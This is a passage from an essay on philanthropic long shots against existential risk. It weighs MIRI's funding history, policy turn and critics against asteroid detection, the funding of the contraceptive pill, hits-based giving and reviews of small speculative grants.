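The grants total about $14.6 million, but they don't show that Karnofsky had become convinced of the value of the institute's research. According to a summary of *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)*, Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that the research was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, produced transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy paid anyway, partly because the institute had described the alignment problem early and partly because its research might improve. Before the second grant, Open Philanthropy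 still found it difficult to judge the technical quality of the work. It set the amount of the fourth grant by combining the judgements of a committee, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2020)*.

Eight months after that last and largest grant, the institute announced that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. The advisers had doubted the institute's older, more mathematical programme, so this doesn't quite prove them right, but neither programme produced the breakthrough a funder might have hoped for.

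### From research to persuasion

The institute spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and in 2023 made policy and public communication its priorities. It now wants governments to agree to halt work on AI more intelligent than people. MIRI describes its policy efforts as "very unlikely to save us" and every other plan it knows of as even less likely to work. That is close to the argument the institute's representatives used to disown, though "very unlikely" may mean much better odds than the 1 in 2,000 that Yudkowsky considered negligible.

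Some people disagreed with the change. One staff member thought research was what the institute did best. A reader of the announcement noted that only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that so few attempts were little evidence that the problem was hopeless. On the Effective Altruism Forum, some people praised MIRI for its humility, but one critic predicted that it would fail to influence politics and would discourage people from technical research.

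In 2025 the institute spent about $7.1 million. Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. Its staff drafted an international agreement to stop the race towards superintelligence, and its chief executive testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. MIRI (2025) reports that several members of the US Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but adds that it is not yet clear how much of this will lead to action.

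MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025 brought in $3.4 million, against a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) also reports gifts of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together, the three sums are about thirty times the institute's budget for 2009. Its writers now also publish daily news and commentary about AI, a service introduced in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

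### Credit, blame and a crowded field

People who think well of the institute mostly credit it with seeing the problem early. One employee, commenting on the MIRI (2025) appeal, called the institute's mathematical research "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of how artificial agents behave. This is an insider's opinion, given in reply to readers who wanted a list of results and a reason to fund the institute ahead of similar groups.

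The most serious charge against the institute is that its warnings helped start the race it now wants to stop. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky's criticism of Altman may have influenced this claim, and others might have founded similar companies a few years later anyway. But if Altman is right, Karnofsky's fear came true in a different way. Karnofsky had worried that the institute would steer engineers towards a dangerous design, but it instead convinced ambitious people that the technology was possible.

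Premise 3 no longer holds for the field as a whole. In 2012 Muehlhauser could name only two organisations that worked directly on reducing the risk from AI. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 people working on it full time. Zvi's *AI #189* noted that in October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund was offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI laboratories to inspect each other. Even the smaller sum is nine times what the institute had available to spend in 2009. The field is still tiny compared with the AI industry, and particular lines of research may have nobody working on them. But a donor can't infer from the field's history that a particular line is neglected, and has to check each one.

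### The search for dangerous asteroids

In the early 1970s a handful of astronomers looked for asteroids that cross the Earth's path, mostly by eye in photographs. Eleanor Helin and Eugene Shoemaker began one such search at Palomar Observatory in California in 1973. More people took an interest after 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an impact had killed off the dinosaurs. In 1994 pieces of a comet struck Jupiter while astronomers watched and left dark marks as big as the Earth.

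In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. It took slightly longer, but astronomers have now found about 95 per cent of them, and none is on course to hit Earth in the next century. Progress has been slower with asteroids between 140 metres and a kilometre across, which could devastate a region. Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of everything above 140 metres by 2020, but in 2025 astronomers had still found fewer than half. NASA's funding for this work also came late, rising from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour, which showed that deflection can work.

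The searchers could measure their progress before any asteroid threatened the Earth. If a new telescope picks up 200 large asteroids and 190 of them are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 95 per cent complete. Nobody working on AI in 2005 had a comparable way to measure progress.

Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across will hit the Earth at about 1 in 6,000 for an average century and, given what astronomers have found, 1 in 120,000 for the coming one. The search lowered the estimate by showing that the asteroids it found weren't going to hit us soon. It offered protection because it might have found one that was. If people had an even chance of deflecting an asteroid found in time, the search had about a 1-in-12,600 chance of preventing an impact (0.95 × 1/6,000 × 0.5). Nothing needed deflecting, but most people now think this long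 shot was worthwhile.

Private donors played a modest part. The Planetary Society, a membership charity, paid for some of Helin's work, but public money covered most of the later search. The largest private attempt, a space telescope called Sentinel, failed. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, whose founders included former astronauts, announced that it would raise about $450 million from donors for the project. Donations fell far short, NASA ended its cooperation in 2015, and the foundation never built the telescope. Accounts that present asteroid detection as a philanthropic success tend not to mention Sentinel.

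### Katharine McCormick and the pill

The standard example of a single donor funding what others would not is the contraceptive pill, which is unrelated to extinction. In the early 1950s the biologist Gregory Pincus wanted to develop the pill, but many American states still restricted contraceptives and the government would not pay for such research. The drug company Searle had turned him down, and Planned Parenthood had given him only small grants.

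Katharine McCormick had a biology degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had inherited a fortune from her husband, whose family made farm machinery. After the campaigner Margaret Sanger introduced her to Pincus in 1953, McCormick paid for nearly all of his work on the pill, about $2 million in total. American regulators approved the drug for menstrual disorders in 1957 and as a contraceptive in 1960.

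McCormick's case fits premise 4 unusually well. She couldn't have developed the pill herself, but she understood the science, followed the work closely, and had found someone who could do it and lacked only money. Others neglected the project because it was controversial, but the controversy had no bearing on whether it would work.

It was also much less of a gamble than the worked example. Researchers had known since the 1930s that the hormone progesterone stops rabbits from ovulating, and Pincus could find out within a few years whether something similar would work in women, safely and by mouth. Chemists at two companies had already made suitable hormones, so somebody else would probably have produced a pill eventually. McCormick's money made it happen sooner, perhaps by many years given the opposition.

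The project also did harm. Starting in 1956, Pincus and his colleagues tested the pill on women in Puerto Rico at doses far higher than modern ones. They told the women little about the risks and didn't tell them they were taking part in an experiment.

### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky used the pill as an example in *Hits-based Giving*, a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He argued that philanthropy may resemble venture capital, in which most investments disappoint and a few enormous successes pay for the rest. On this view, a funder should be willing to support a project that is more than 90 per cent likely to fail. She shouldn't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, since a project with both would probably have found funding already. Instead, Karnofsky wanted her to know the subject and the people well, and to be wary of overconfidence.

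Venture investors have data showing that a few successes produce most of their returns. *In Praise of Failure* (Benedict Evans, 2016) covers more than 7,000 venture investments between 1985 and 2014. About half lost money. About 6 per cent returned at least ten times the amount invested, and these produced about 60 per cent of all the returns.

The same man had dismissed the appeal to "even a chance" four years earlier, but the two positions are compatible. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants to unrelated projects. How much she can learn from the results depends on how likely each project is to succeed:

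| Each project's chance | Successes to expect | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

If a funder thinks each of her projects has a 1-in-10 chance of success and all 100 fail, she knows she was wrong. But if she thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000, as in the worked example, 100 failures are what she would expect, and also what she would see if every project were hopeless. She would need about 3,000 failures in a row before the result was surprising (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 per cent), and at $1 million per project, that would cost $3 billion. Hits-based giving therefore supports funding long shots that succeed often enough for someone to notice, but offers much less support for the worked example.

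### How often small speculative grants succeed

In 2021 NunoSempere reviewed grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made in 2018 and 2019, mostly to individuals or small groups. He relied largely on public information and compared each grantee's results with what the fund could have expected when it made the grant.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
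| As good as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information to tell | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected. The figure rises to 65 per cent if we leave out the six he couldn't judge. But grantees with nothing to show are probably less likely to publish, so the lower figure may be nearer the truth. He excluded another five grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

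A success rate of a half sounds much too high for long shots, but it follows from how he defined success. A grantee who promised to write three papers on AI safety and wrote three good ones counts as a success, whether or not the papers lowered any risk. The review therefore measures how often grantees do the work they were paid for. This is useful for premise 4, and a donor could use it as the first factor in an estimate. If she gives the team a 50 per cent chance of finishing its work, and finished work a 1-in-500 chance of achieving the project's aim, she is back at 1 in 1,000, but only the 50 per cent has any data behind it.

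ACX Grants, run by the blogger Scott Alexander, is harder to score. Its first round, in late 2021, gave about $1.5 million to some forty projects, most of them unrelated to extinction. Alexander has since published updates on the projects, but these come mainly from the grantees, and some didn't send one. A success rate based on the updates would probably be too high, because people whose projects have collapsed have less reason to write in. The projects also had very different aims, from laboratory research to changes in the law, so a single percentage would mean little.

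### Forgotten failures and invisible successes

The best-known cases give a misleading idea of the odds. McCormick became famous because the pill worked, and nobody has compiled a list of the heiresses who funded drugs that failed. Suppose that 1,000 people fund neglected projects and 10 of the projects succeed. If writers remember all the successes but only 1 in 100 of the failures, a reader will hear of 10 successes and about 10 failures, and may conclude that such projects work half the time, when the true rate is 1 in 100. In 2012 Karnofsky warned about this survivorship bias. When people estimate what an organisation might achieve, they tend to think of organisations whose achievements they have heard of, which are unusually good.

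It is also hard to tell whether work on existential risk has succeeded, because a disaster that was prevented looks the same as one that was never going to happen. A doctor who treats 1,000 patients, each with a 10 per cent chance of a heart attack, can see whether about 50 have one instead of 100, but we can observe only one outcome for humanity. If the project in the worked example succeeds, humanity's chance of survival rises from 95 to 95.1 per cent. Nobody will be left to review the grant if humanity doesn't survive, and survival would be almost no evidence that the money was well spent, because it is only 1.001 times as likely if the project succeeds as if it fails.

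The same problem makes it impossible to reach a final judgment on the institute. Between 2019 and 2024 it spent from $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year, or very roughly $40 million in all. At $5,000 per life saved, spending that money on bed nets would have saved 8,000 people. To do as much good for people now alive, the institute would have had to lower the risk of extinction by about one part in a million. Historians could not detect a change that small, whether the institute had raised the risk or lowered it.

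People judge such work by things they can count, such as staff, papers, donations and readers. These are poor substitutes for measuring success, because an organisation can grow for twenty-five years while the danger it was meant to prevent grows faster. MIRI itself acknowledges the problem, writing that its aim is a world that understands the danger and responds to it adequately, not media coverage.

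Even a correct forecast of what the institute would achieve might not have helped an early donor decide whether to give. Suppose someone had told her in 2005 that it would persuade some very influential people that machines more intelligent than humans were possible and important. It did, but its admirers consider this its main achievement, while its critics consider it the main harm it did.
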